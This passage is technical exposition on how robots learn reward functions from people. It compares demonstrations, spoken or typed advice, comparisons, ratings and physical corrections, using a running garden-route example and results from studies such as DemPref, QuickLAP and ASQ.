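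Demonstrations remained effective because the teacher did not need to know what the learner saw. Most demonstrators played for the highest score, which required knowing only the objects' values. They could have picked up a bad object without penalty to show what it was worth, but Sumers and colleagues found no such strategy. In the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, by contrast, demonstrators took detours and looped back over safe tiles. The demonstrators in the Sumers experiment had only eight seconds, which may have been too short for this kind of teaching.

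Chat and demonstration tied when compared per round. Chat teachers had no time limit, so the tie does not show that the two are equally efficient per minute.

### What the learners came to believe

Two learners can reach the same score with different beliefs about which objects are valuable. To infer what each learner believed, Sumers and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to the learners. They modelled the value a learner assigned to an object as a weighted sum of 19 features: four colours, three shapes, and 12 colour-shape combinations. The combinations are necessary because pink makes a circle more valuable but doesn't change the value of a triangle, so no single weight on pink can be right for both.

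With φ(x) for the features of object x and θ for the learner's believed weights, the model is

U(x) = θ·φ(x)
P(collect x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U(x)))
value of a cluster = Σ U(x)·P(collect x)
P(choose a cluster) ∝ exp(value of the cluster)

When the learner reaches an object's cluster, it collects the object 88% of the time if U = 2. The researchers added a prior that favours weights near zero, like the one Ramachandran and Amir suggested, and found the most probable weights for each learner's last three rounds.

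Learners who had watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general than learners who had used chat. Only learners whose chat teachers could see the shapes and colours gave the right weight to the combination of pink and circle. Every group mistakenly gave some weight to pink alone, though players who could see the values showed no preference for it.

Three rounds provide three choices of cluster and about 15 decisions to collect or leave an object, which is very little data for estimating 19 weights. Each learner's estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior, and the differences between groups are more reliable than any individual result.

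The results also fit what each signal can convey. When a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner cannot tell whether the colour, the shape or the combination made it valuable. If the teacher collects three circles and scores 18, the learner knows only the total, not that two circles were worth 8 each and the third only 2. A teacher using chat can state these values directly, but many began with the most valuable objects and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

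Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then using language for corrections. *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language* (2023) found that this order worked better than the reverse when one program taught another.

### When the concept gets harder

The 2020 game used a single rule. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) varied how complicated the rule was. Each object was now worth +1 or −1 and was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Under the simplest rule, one of these features decided the object's value, so all pink objects might be good. Under the middle rule, two features decided it, so solid pink and hollow blue objects might be good. The hardest rule used all three features.

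In the first experiment, 208 pairs completed ten rounds, and every teacher could see the features. At the end, learners stated the value of each of the eight possible objects. Learners taught through language did better overall, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. In the fitted regression, the odds of a correct answer were 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstrations for the simplest rule, 2.3 times as high for the middle one and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Both groups found the hardest rule difficult. Learners who had watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak (p = 0.045).

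In the second experiment, 284 pairs used only the simplest and middle rules, and half of the conditions hid the features from the teacher. As in 2020, hiding them made teaching by language much worse but did not affect teaching by demonstration. With the middle rule, language lost its advantage. With the simplest rule, most learners eventually worked out the values, but those taught by language without shared features took longer, so their pairs earned fewer points than pairs who used demonstrations.

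Most teachers who could not see the features wrote more than those who could, but conveyed less. One teacher got around the problem by typing out the value of every object in every round.

With the middle rule, demonstrators rated their task easy, while their learners rated it hard, whether or not the teacher could see the features. With language, teacher and learner both rated the task easy when they shared the features and hard when they did not. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round, so demonstrators again mostly played well and left the learner to find the rule.

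### Why this does not settle the case of linear rewards

The middle rule cannot be a linear reward in the raw features. A solid pink object and a hollow blue object have the same features in total as a solid blue object and a hollow pink object, so any linear reward must give the two pairs the same total value. In the game, the first pair is worth 2 and the second is worth −2. A similar argument shows that the hardest rule cannot be a linear reward either.

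The rule becomes linear only if the learner gains a new feature, "solid and pink, or hollow and blue". A teacher who types those words supplies the missing feature, much as FLEX uses a correction to add one. This is an advantage of language, but supplying a feature is different from conveying how much weight a known feature should have.

Language had little advantage for the simplest rule, the only one that is linear in the raw features. But that rule involves no trade-off, because only one of the three features counts. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the gardener should state or demonstrate that crossing a flower bed is as bad as five more minutes of walking. Yu and colleagues did use linear rewards, and messages also outperformed demonstrations on their larger tasks, but probably because two demonstrations provide so few inequalities.

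### Telling a learner what to do or what things are worth

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, study a reward that is linear. A mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, and its reward is the sum of two weights:

- green +2, red 0, blue −2
- spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1

Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, and the learner picks one. A speaker who knows the weights sees the first patch and says one thing. The learner then picks from that patch and from H − 1 others that the speaker has not seen. The horizon H measures the learner's autonomy. When H = 1, the speaker supervises the learner's only choice, and when H is large, the learner mostly acts alone.

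The speaker can give an instruction, which names a mushroom to take, or a description, which gives the weight of one feature. A literal learner follows an instruction whenever that mushroom is present and otherwise picks at random. From a description, it learns one weight and expects the others to average zero. The speaker wants the learner to earn as much as possible per patch:

U = (1/H)·U_present + (1 − 1/H)·U_future

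U_present is the reward from the patch in view and U_future is the average reward from a patch nobody has seen yet.

When the learner acts once, no description can beat the best instruction, because an instruction can always name the best mushroom in view. In later patches, however, that mushroom is present only a third of the time. If its reward is r, the other eight kinds average −r/8, since all nine add up to zero. The instruction therefore earns

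U_future = r/3 + (2/3)·(−r/8) = r/4

Even "take the spotted green one", which names the best kind of all, earns only 0.75 per later patch. "Green is +2" applies much more often, because 64 of the 84 possible patches contain a green mushroom. Green mushrooms average 2 and the others average −1, so it earns

U_future = (64/84)·2 + (20/84)·(−1) = 1.29

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1). The table gives the total reward for each of three things the speaker could say.

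| What the speaker says | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 2.89 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 0.95 | 2.24 | 3.52 |

The instruction is best for one or two patches. For three or more, the speaker should talk about green, although nothing green is in sight. Sumers and colleagues also let the learner make occasional mistakes, which hardly changes these numbers. In their simulations over all 84 starting patches, speakers likewise moved from instructions to descriptions as the horizon grew, and gave only descriptions when it was long. Larger patches favour instructions, because a single feature is then less likely to pick out the best mushroom in view.

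The garden example has the same trade-off. The instruction "Take route A" determines which route to choose at home, but is useless in a garden without a route A. The statement "A flower bed is as bad as five more minutes" is enough to choose a route in the neighbouring garden, but not at home.

### Working out how far a remark applies

A learner can also use the remark to infer why the speaker chose it. The pragmatic robot in the third garden reasons the same way, except that here the speaker is trying to raise the learner's reward rather than the accuracy of its beliefs. How much the learner should conclude depends on the horizon the speaker had in mind. If the speaker was thinking only of the first patch, "take the spotted red one" shows that this mushroom is better than the other two there but gives no evidence about green mushrooms. If the speaker was thinking of many patches, the same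 words suggest that spotted red mushrooms are good in general.

The learner may not know which it was. Sumers and colleagues therefore have it infer the horizon along with the weights:

P(w | remark, patch) ∝ Σ_H P(remark | w, patch, H)·P(H)·P(w)

Speakers with short horizons prefer instructions and those with long horizons prefer descriptions, so the learner can infer something about a speaker's horizon from the type of remark. It generalises cautiously from an instruction and widely from a description. This addresses Milli and Dragan's worry about robots that assume too much about their teachers, because the learner does not have to fix its assumption about the speaker in advance.

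### What 99 people told the tourists

To test the theory, Sumers and colleagues asked people to act as mushroom guides. Each guide advised 28 tourists, each of whom would visit one, two or four patches. The guide could see only the first patch. Guides chose their advice from menus with nine instructions and 16 descriptions. After excluding people who failed the attention checks, the researchers had 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 guides.

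The guides behaved much as the theory predicts. They favoured instructions for tourists who were visiting one patch and descriptions for the others, and 93 of the 99 used both. Unlike the model speaker, the guides almost always told the truth. The model speaker would exaggerate if this led the tourist to better mushrooms, for example by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1.

The researchers then gave the advice to several simulated learners. The first column shows the average reward from a new patch, where random picks earn 0 and perfect knowledge earns 1.75. The second column shows the regret after 25 choices when the learner also discovers rewards by picking mushrooms itself.

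| Learner | Reward from a new patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The learner that inferred the horizon did slightly better on new patches than the one that was given it, presumably because the guides did not follow the theory exactly. One piece of advice, interpreted pragmatically, raised the learner's performance just over halfway from the level of random picks to that of perfect knowledge.

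To measure regret, the researchers used a learner that chose mushrooms by Thompson sampling. Before each choice, it drew one set of weights from its current beliefs and picked the best mushroom for those weights. It then updated its beliefs after seeing the reward. Advice cut regret by up to 22%. A learner that took the advice literally still got about 70% of that benefit, so having some advice mattered more than interpreting it beyond its literal meaning. How much advice helps depends on how hard the mushrooms are to learn about without it. The researchers chose a fairly easy setting, and noisier rewards would make advice more valuable.

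Pragmatic reading helped only with instructions. Compared with the literal learner, the pragmatic learner that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more per patch after an instruction and 0.07 less after a description. It did worse on descriptions because it allowed for exaggeration when the guides were telling the truth. By these figures, a learner that read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97.

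The literal learner is also a weak baseline for instructions. When it is told to take the spotted red mushroom, it infers nothing about red or spots, whereas ordinary IRL would learn something from seeing a person pick that mushroom over two others. It also keeps obeying after it has found something better. Fifty-seven percent of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall, usually because the best kind was not in the patch. The weak baseline may be why pragmatic reading helped here but not in Milli and Dragan's test, where the literal robot already inferred weights from what people did.

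The guides passed a quiz on the exact weights before they started and could look them up at any time, which a gardener would not be able to do. The people Morris and colleagues studied reported their own weights with noticeable errors. An error in a description affects every later patch, while a mistaken instruction affects only the patches that contain that mushroom.

### Programs that learn from people

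In the two *Show or tell?* studies, the learners were people, who already had long practice at interpreting chat messages. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) gave the same advice to people and to a program. They used ten video games in which players had to discover the rules, and 120 people played five games each. A third learned only by playing, a third also read advice from an earlier human player, and a third also read advice written by the program. The program keeps 20 candidate sets of rules. To interpret a message, it uses a language model to estimate, for each set, how likely someone who believed those rules would be to write that message.

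Advice written by people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. Warnings were especially useful. In four of the games, players warned of a danger died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, which players cannot learn from a sentence.

About 11% of the messages contained errors, and an error could keep readers from having the experience that would have corrected it. In one game, a person and a program both read a false warning about harmless green blocks and never touched them in their first three attempts. Other players touched the blocks five times on average in the same period.

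The program learned more from advice written by another copy of itself than from advice written by people, but for human learners the difference was not significant. Colas and colleagues attributed the program's result to style, because it still did better with advice that a copy had written from human players' games than with the players' own messages. People offered strategies, feelings and analogies such as "orange is like terminator", which other people could use but the program could not. So the 2020 and 2023 results for chat may overstate what a robot would learn from the same words. However, Colas and colleagues had no demonstration condition, and their learners had to discover the rules of a game rather than what another person wanted.

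### Longer tasks

The tasks in the three Sumers studies are short, either eight seconds of collecting or one mushroom per patch. Longer tasks change what people say. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed people recordings of tasks such as sorting objects into bins and asked what they would tell another person to do. When tasks had more steps, people left more unsaid. They grouped several movements into one phrase and relied on the listener to look at the scene.

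Xu and Wu then gave instructions of this kind to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and words into robot movements. The robots did fairly well when they had to look at the scene to work out which object a phrase referred to. They did much worse when the instruction left out part of the task or did not divide it into steps. "I want the objects sorted by color" is close to a description, since it states what the person values and leaves the actions to the robot. According to the theory of horizons, people should use such remarks with robots that act alone, but a robot can benefit only if it can work out the actions. The experiment measures how well these robots turn words into actions. It does not measure how much the words reveal about preferences, because the robots do not infer a reward.

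The experiments that do infer a reward from people over several steps use language to supplement another signal. The people who typed corrections for FLEX also gave demonstrations, and by the end of the sequence the system had learned the intended rewards. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, 12 people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee by answering comparisons. In half of the conditions, the robot first named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature made the recovered reward significantly more accurate, the questions easier to answer and the workload lower. But participants did not significantly prefer it, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Neither study shows whether telling would have worked better than showing.

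### The missing ratings

No one in the Sumers studies taught by giving ratings, but two kinds of feedback in the 2020 game were similar. Learners saw an exact total after every round, a numerical reward for the objects they had collected. Untaught players had only these totals to learn from and scored 59. Chat teachers who could not see shapes and colours often gave the values of single objects, as in "first one was -7", and their learners also scored 59.

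In theory, exact numbers for single objects should have been very informative, but to use one, the learner has to know which object it belongs to and remember what that object looked like. People reading a chat window after an eight-second round apparently struggled with this. A robot that had recorded the round might not, if it could work out which object was "first". These teachers also mixed their numbers with other remarks, so we can't tell from this result how a group that gave only ratings would have done.

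*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collected ratings from only eight people. A program trained on their ratings of a simulated arm did slightly worse than one trained on simulated ratings. This suggests that human ratings can be useful for training even when they are noisy, but the comparison didn't include other kinds of teaching. Metz and colleagues compared ratings with other signals, but only with simulated teachers.

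## Combining signals and choosing what to ask

A gardener who works with a robot for a season will give it more than one kind of signal, such as a walk, a comparison and a remark. The robot can combine them in one calculation. It can also choose what to ask for next, and the best choice depends on how reliable the gardener is with each kind of signal.

### One posterior from several signals

Bayes' rule combines signals by multiplying their likelihoods. For demonstrations D, corrections C and preferences Q, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write

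P(w | D, C, Q) ∝ P(D | w)·P(C | w)·P(Q | w)·P(w)

Each factor comes from its own model of the teacher. Suppose the robot is undecided between mud penalties of 2 and 1, with β = 1. Seeing the gardener walk along route A raises its belief in the penalty of 2 from 50% to 70%. If the gardener also says that A is better than B, the belief rises to 86%. If the gardener then rates route B at −7, with σ = 1, the belief reaches 98%, because the rating would be off by two standard deviations if the penalty were 1.

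One signal can also provide information that another lacks. The careless gardener's 100 walks narrowed the possible weights to a line, and a single accurate rating of −6 for route A would narrow them to one point on that line.

Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent once the weights are known. Suppose the gardener walks along A and then says "A is better than B" just to be consistent. The remark adds no information, so the robot should still be 70% sure, but multiplication gives 86%. After five such remarks it gives 99.7%. Errors with a shared cause have the same effect. A gardener who wrongly thinks route B has flooded will avoid it, criticise it and rate it low, and each new signal makes the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

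If the robot assumes the wrong β for one signal, that signal can outweigh the others. Suppose the true mud penalty is 2, and the gardener answers comparisons with β = 1 but walks so carelessly that β is 0.1. The gardener walks through the mud once and says that A is better than B. With the right values of β, the robot gives the right penalty a probability of 70%. If it assumes β = 5 for walks, that probability is only 2%, and the gardener would have to prefer A to B six times before the robot favoured the right penalty.

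### A reliability for each kind of signal

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* therefore recommends measuring β separately for each kind of feedback. The robot asks the person to pretend to have a given reward function, collects their feedback, and finds the β that makes that feedback most probable. In simulation, five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05.

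Fitting β can also compensate for some biases that the exponential choice rule does not describe. One simulated person was both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments. The robot's regret was 0.37 with a default β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when it knew the exact biases, on a scale where random behaviour has a regret of 1. Fitting did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the best β for them varied with the reward.

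The researchers then asked seven people to teach five reward functions on a coloured grid, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using controls that slipped. For each reward, the robot fitted β using data from the other four. Fitting β improved the rewards it learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

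This kind of calibration requires people to act on a reward that is not their own, which may be difficult outside a laboratory. The robot in the garden has a partial substitute. From many walks, it can estimate the difference in reward between A and B multiplied by the β for walks, and from many comparisons, it can estimate the same difference multiplied by the β for comparisons. Dividing one by the other gives the relative reliability of the two signals, even if the robot knows none of the weights.

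### Demonstrations first, then questions

DemPref, a method from Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, uses demonstrations to form a first belief about the weights and comparisons to refine it. The first belief is

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D · w·Σφ(ξ)) · P(w)

where the sum runs over the demonstrated paths ξ. The formula leaves out the sum over alternative paths that the exponential choice rule divides by, and in the garden this would matter. Both candidate mud penalties give route A a reward of −6, so a walk along A would leave the robot at 50%, not 70%. It would also make the robot more inclined to believe that minutes are good, since minutes are all that route A contains. In most of the experiments β_D was only 0.02, which keeps such effects weak.

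The robot then chooses its questions for information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unsure the robot is of what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be of their answer, averaged over the weights the robot considers possible. A good question is one the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot cannot predict.

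An earlier criterion, volume removal, scores a question only by how unpredictable its answer is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this criterion, no question scores higher than asking someone to compare a path with itself. That question's information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the robot that is undecided about mud, asking the gardener to compare A with B at β = 1 gains 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits.

#### Why the order matters

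The order of the signals doesn't affect the posterior, but it does affect which questions the robot chooses. Suppose the robot asks a perfectly reliable gardener whether A is better than B, then watches the gardener walk along A. The question was unnecessary, because the walk alone would have given the same answer. If the robot had watched the walk first, it could have asked about the paths in the second garden instead, which the walk doesn't settle.

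Bıyık and colleagues state as a theorem that collecting demonstrations before choosing questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof is sound for a single question. For a series, they assume that choosing the most informative question at each step gives the largest total gain, which is not guaranteed. In their simulations, with one demonstration and up to 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but the differences were small.

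#### When to stop asking

Each question also takes the person's time, so DemPref subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when the penalty outweighs the gain for every remaining question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal on average. Later answers tend to repeat what earlier ones revealed, so if the best single question is not worth asking, a longer series won't be either.

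Say the robot can only ask the gardener to compare A with B, and the designer has it ask only when it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits of information. The expected gain from the first question is 0.16 bits, so the robot asks it. If the gardener says A, the expected gain from a second question is 0.13 bits, so the robot asks again. If the gardener says A again, the expected gain from a third is only 0.07 bits, so the robot stops, 88% sure that the mud penalty is 2. If the first two answers disagree, the robot is back at 50% and keeps asking.

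#### Results in simulation and with people

With one demonstration, a simulated learner needed many fewer comparisons to get equally close to the true weights, as the table shows. The learner used volume removal to pick the questions.

| Task | With one demonstration | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving. For the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality demonstrations on that task, which concentrated the belief on the wrong reward functions.

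In one study, 15 people taught a real Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better in a new layout after the mixed teaching, and they preferred that system. After demonstrations alone, the robot often did not even reach for the goal, because it had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. However, people did not find the mixed system easier, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

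The questions in that study still came from volume removal. In a second study, people answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, without knowing which were which. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two tasks where they also judged the robot's behaviour, they preferred the behaviour it had learned from those questions.

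### When a question beats another demonstration

The theorem about order compares different sequences of the same kinds of input, so it can't determine whether a robot should ask for another demonstration or another comparison. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that this choice depends on β, even when β is the same for both kinds of input. Demonstrations were more informative when the teacher was reliable, and comparisons were more informative when the teacher was careless.

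The same reversal occurs in the garden example. Suppose the mud penalty is either 1 or 2, the flower-bed penalty is either 3 or 5, and the robot considers all four combinations equally likely.

| β | Gain from one walk | Gain from the best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 bits | 0.94 bits, for A with B |
| 0.5 | 0.076 bits | 0.080 bits, for B with C |

The robot can learn about both penalties at once from a reliable gardener's walk. A careless gardener often takes a route that reveals little about either, whereas in a comparison the robot can leave out the less useful options. The difference is small with three routes, but a demonstrator usually has far more to choose from.

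The robot also needs the right β to choose good questions. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A robot that assumed 1 for all three signals chose poor questions, and choosing with the right values made a large difference. When demonstrations were the most reliable signal and the default β was too high for every signal, using the right values to interpret the answers had a significant effect.

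*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system that compares the expected information gain from demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and approval or disapproval, then picks both the type of question and its content. In four simulated tasks, it learned more accurate rewards than two methods that used one type of question or a fixed pattern. Its advantage was greatest when the robot had to ask again from a situation where it had already received feedback. The designer can also have INQUIRE account for the teacher's effort, so that a tired gardener isn't asked to walk when a quick answer would be enough.

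### A push and a remark together

A person who pushes a robot to correct it often says something at the same time. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the push with the remark because a push changes several features at once, and the remark can indicate which of them the person meant to change.

Suppose the robot's weights are (−2, −3, −1), so it underestimates the penalty for flower beds and sets off along route C. The gardener pushes it onto route A, which changes the features by Δφ = (0, −1, +4). A standard method for learning from corrections adds a multiple of this change to the weights. If the multiple is 0.5, the new weights are (−2, −3.5, +1), and the robot now treats walking as a benefit.

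If the gardener says "Mind the flowers!" while pushing, QuickLAP passes the remark to a language model, together with the change in features and the current weights. The model marks the features the remark is about. It then suggests a change δᵢ in each weight and a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1. The update for each weight is

new wᵢ = wᵢ + (σᵢ²·Δφᵢ + δᵢ) / (σᵢ²/vᵢ + 1)

Here vᵢ sets how freely the weight can move. It is close to zero for features the remark is not about, so those weights barely change. The uncertainty of the remark, σᵢ, is roughly (1 − cᵢ)/cᵢ. When confidence is high, σᵢ is near zero and the weight moves by about δᵢ. When confidence is low, the weight moves by about vᵢ·Δφᵢ, as it would after a push alone.

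Say the language model marks only flower beds and suggests raising their penalty by 2. With v = 0.5 for that feature, the results are:

| Input | New penalty for a flower bed | New penalty for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 3.5 | −1 |
| Push and remark, confidence 0.1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Push and remark, confidence 0.5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Push and remark, confidence 0.9 | 5.0 | 1 |

Even when confidence in the amount is almost zero, the remark prevents the false conclusion about walking. When confidence is high, it also sets the size of the change, which FLEX leaves to demonstrations. But that size is the language model's guess, because the gardener never said how bad it is to cross a flower bed.

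Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, where the simulated person cared most about avoiding traffic cones and other cars. They used six remarks, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table shows the average squared error in the weights after four corrections, with the inferred and true weights on the same scale. In the middle column, the remark only determines which weights may change.

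| Road | Push only | Push, with features marked | QuickLAP | Reduction from push only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several obstacles | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of over 70%, holds only for the two simplest roads. Specific remarks helped more than vague ones. The average error across the roads was 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 after "Be careful", compared with 0.51 for pushes alone.

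In simulation, a version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method. That version still had information about the push, because the language model was given the changes in the features. The full method therefore uses the push twice, directly and through the language model, but its update treats the two as separate evidence. If the gardener's hand slips, both pieces of evidence can be wrong in the same direction.

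Fifteen non-experts taught the simulated car with a steering wheel and spoken remarks. The full method had significantly lower error than corrections or language alone, and participants ranked it highest. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. Learning directly from the physical correction was still useful because people often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any one feature. The method then relied more on their steering. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The researchers had shown participants the behaviour to teach, so the study does not test how well people convey their own preferences.

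### Asking about a neglected feature

In QuickLAP, the person explains a correction. In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot says which feature it is unsure about, and the person responds with new demonstrations. ASQ learns the reward weights entirely from demonstrations, whereas in REVEALE the teacher's judgment of the robot's explanation constrains the weights directly.

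The method starts from the idea that people may attend to some features and neglect others, so each feature i has its own rationality parameter:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ·wᵢ·φᵢ(ξ))

From demonstrations, the robot can infer only the products βᵢ·wᵢ. If the gardener is in a hurry and forgets about mud, β for mud is zero, and with β = 1 for the other features the gardener takes route B 94% of the time. Someone who does not mind mud would do the same, so the robot cannot learn from any number of these walks whether the gardener forgot about mud or does not mind it.

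#### Finding the feature to ask about

ASQ looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If a lawn has many equally quick paths that cross anywhere from zero to three metres of mud, a gardener who is trying to avoid mud picks a nearly dry path every time, while one who is not thinking about mud picks any of them. High variance therefore suggests that the teacher either overlooked the feature or does not care about it, and the robot has to ask which.

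The home garden shows that a simple variance threshold would not be enough. Route B is the best of the three on flower beds and minutes alone, so a gardener who neglects mud crosses two metres of it almost every time. The variance in mud is 0.24, compared with 0.67 for a gardener who attends to it at β = 1. ASQ instead simulates demonstrators who attend to each possible set of features and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they neglect it. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the real demonstrations. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, because these also vary a lot.

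The robot names the neglected feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it fits the weights by maximum entropy, it assumes a low β for that feature in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new demonstrations, and the reverse for the other features. A gardener concentrating on mud may pay less attention to the flowers, and the robot should not infer that the gardener now cares less about them.

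#### Simulated teachers

The simulations used a robot arm carrying coffee across a table. The arm had to keep the cup upright and low, and stay away from a person and a laptop. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, followed by up to five more. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 test paths that the learned reward ranked highest.

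When the teacher had neglected one feature, ASQ did better than asking about randomly chosen features and came close to a version that was told which feature it was. The advantage was smaller for some pairs of features. Neglect did not always do harm, because paths that were good on the other three features often kept the cup low anyway. With four irrelevant objects added to the table, ASQ still matched or beat the random methods.

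#### Three ways to ask people

Twelve people who knew the four objectives then guided a real Franka robot arm by hand. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first showed how it would move, and in a third it named the neglected feature. It always named the right one, so this study did not test how ASQ detects neglected features. In every condition, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. The researchers added these to a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how the learned reward changed on a normalised scale.

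| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its movement | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The difference was statistically significant, but the three conditions differed in more than how the robot asked. The robot adjusted β for each feature only when it had named one, since otherwise it could not know what people were attending to. Without this adjustment, the result for naming the feature was −0.017, about the same as for the other two. With the adjustment in every condition, naming still did best, but the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature seems to have helped mainly because the robot then knew how to interpret the demonstrations that followed.

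Naming the feature changed what people demonstrated. After hearing the feature's name, most said they had emphasised it, while after watching the robot move they often picked the wrong feature. Their demonstrations also varied more on the features the robot had not named, which is the assumption behind the weighting. But the average distance from the named object hardly changed. Naming the feature did not reduce the workload, and people did not prefer it to watching the robot. Five chose each, and two chose the plain request.

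Part of the problem was the robot's wording, which named the relevant feature but didn't make clear what people should show about it. Some people took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour, or first asking whether the feature matters at all. If the gardener said that mud does not matter, the robot would know that the muddy walks showed indifference, and the gardener would not have to repeat them.
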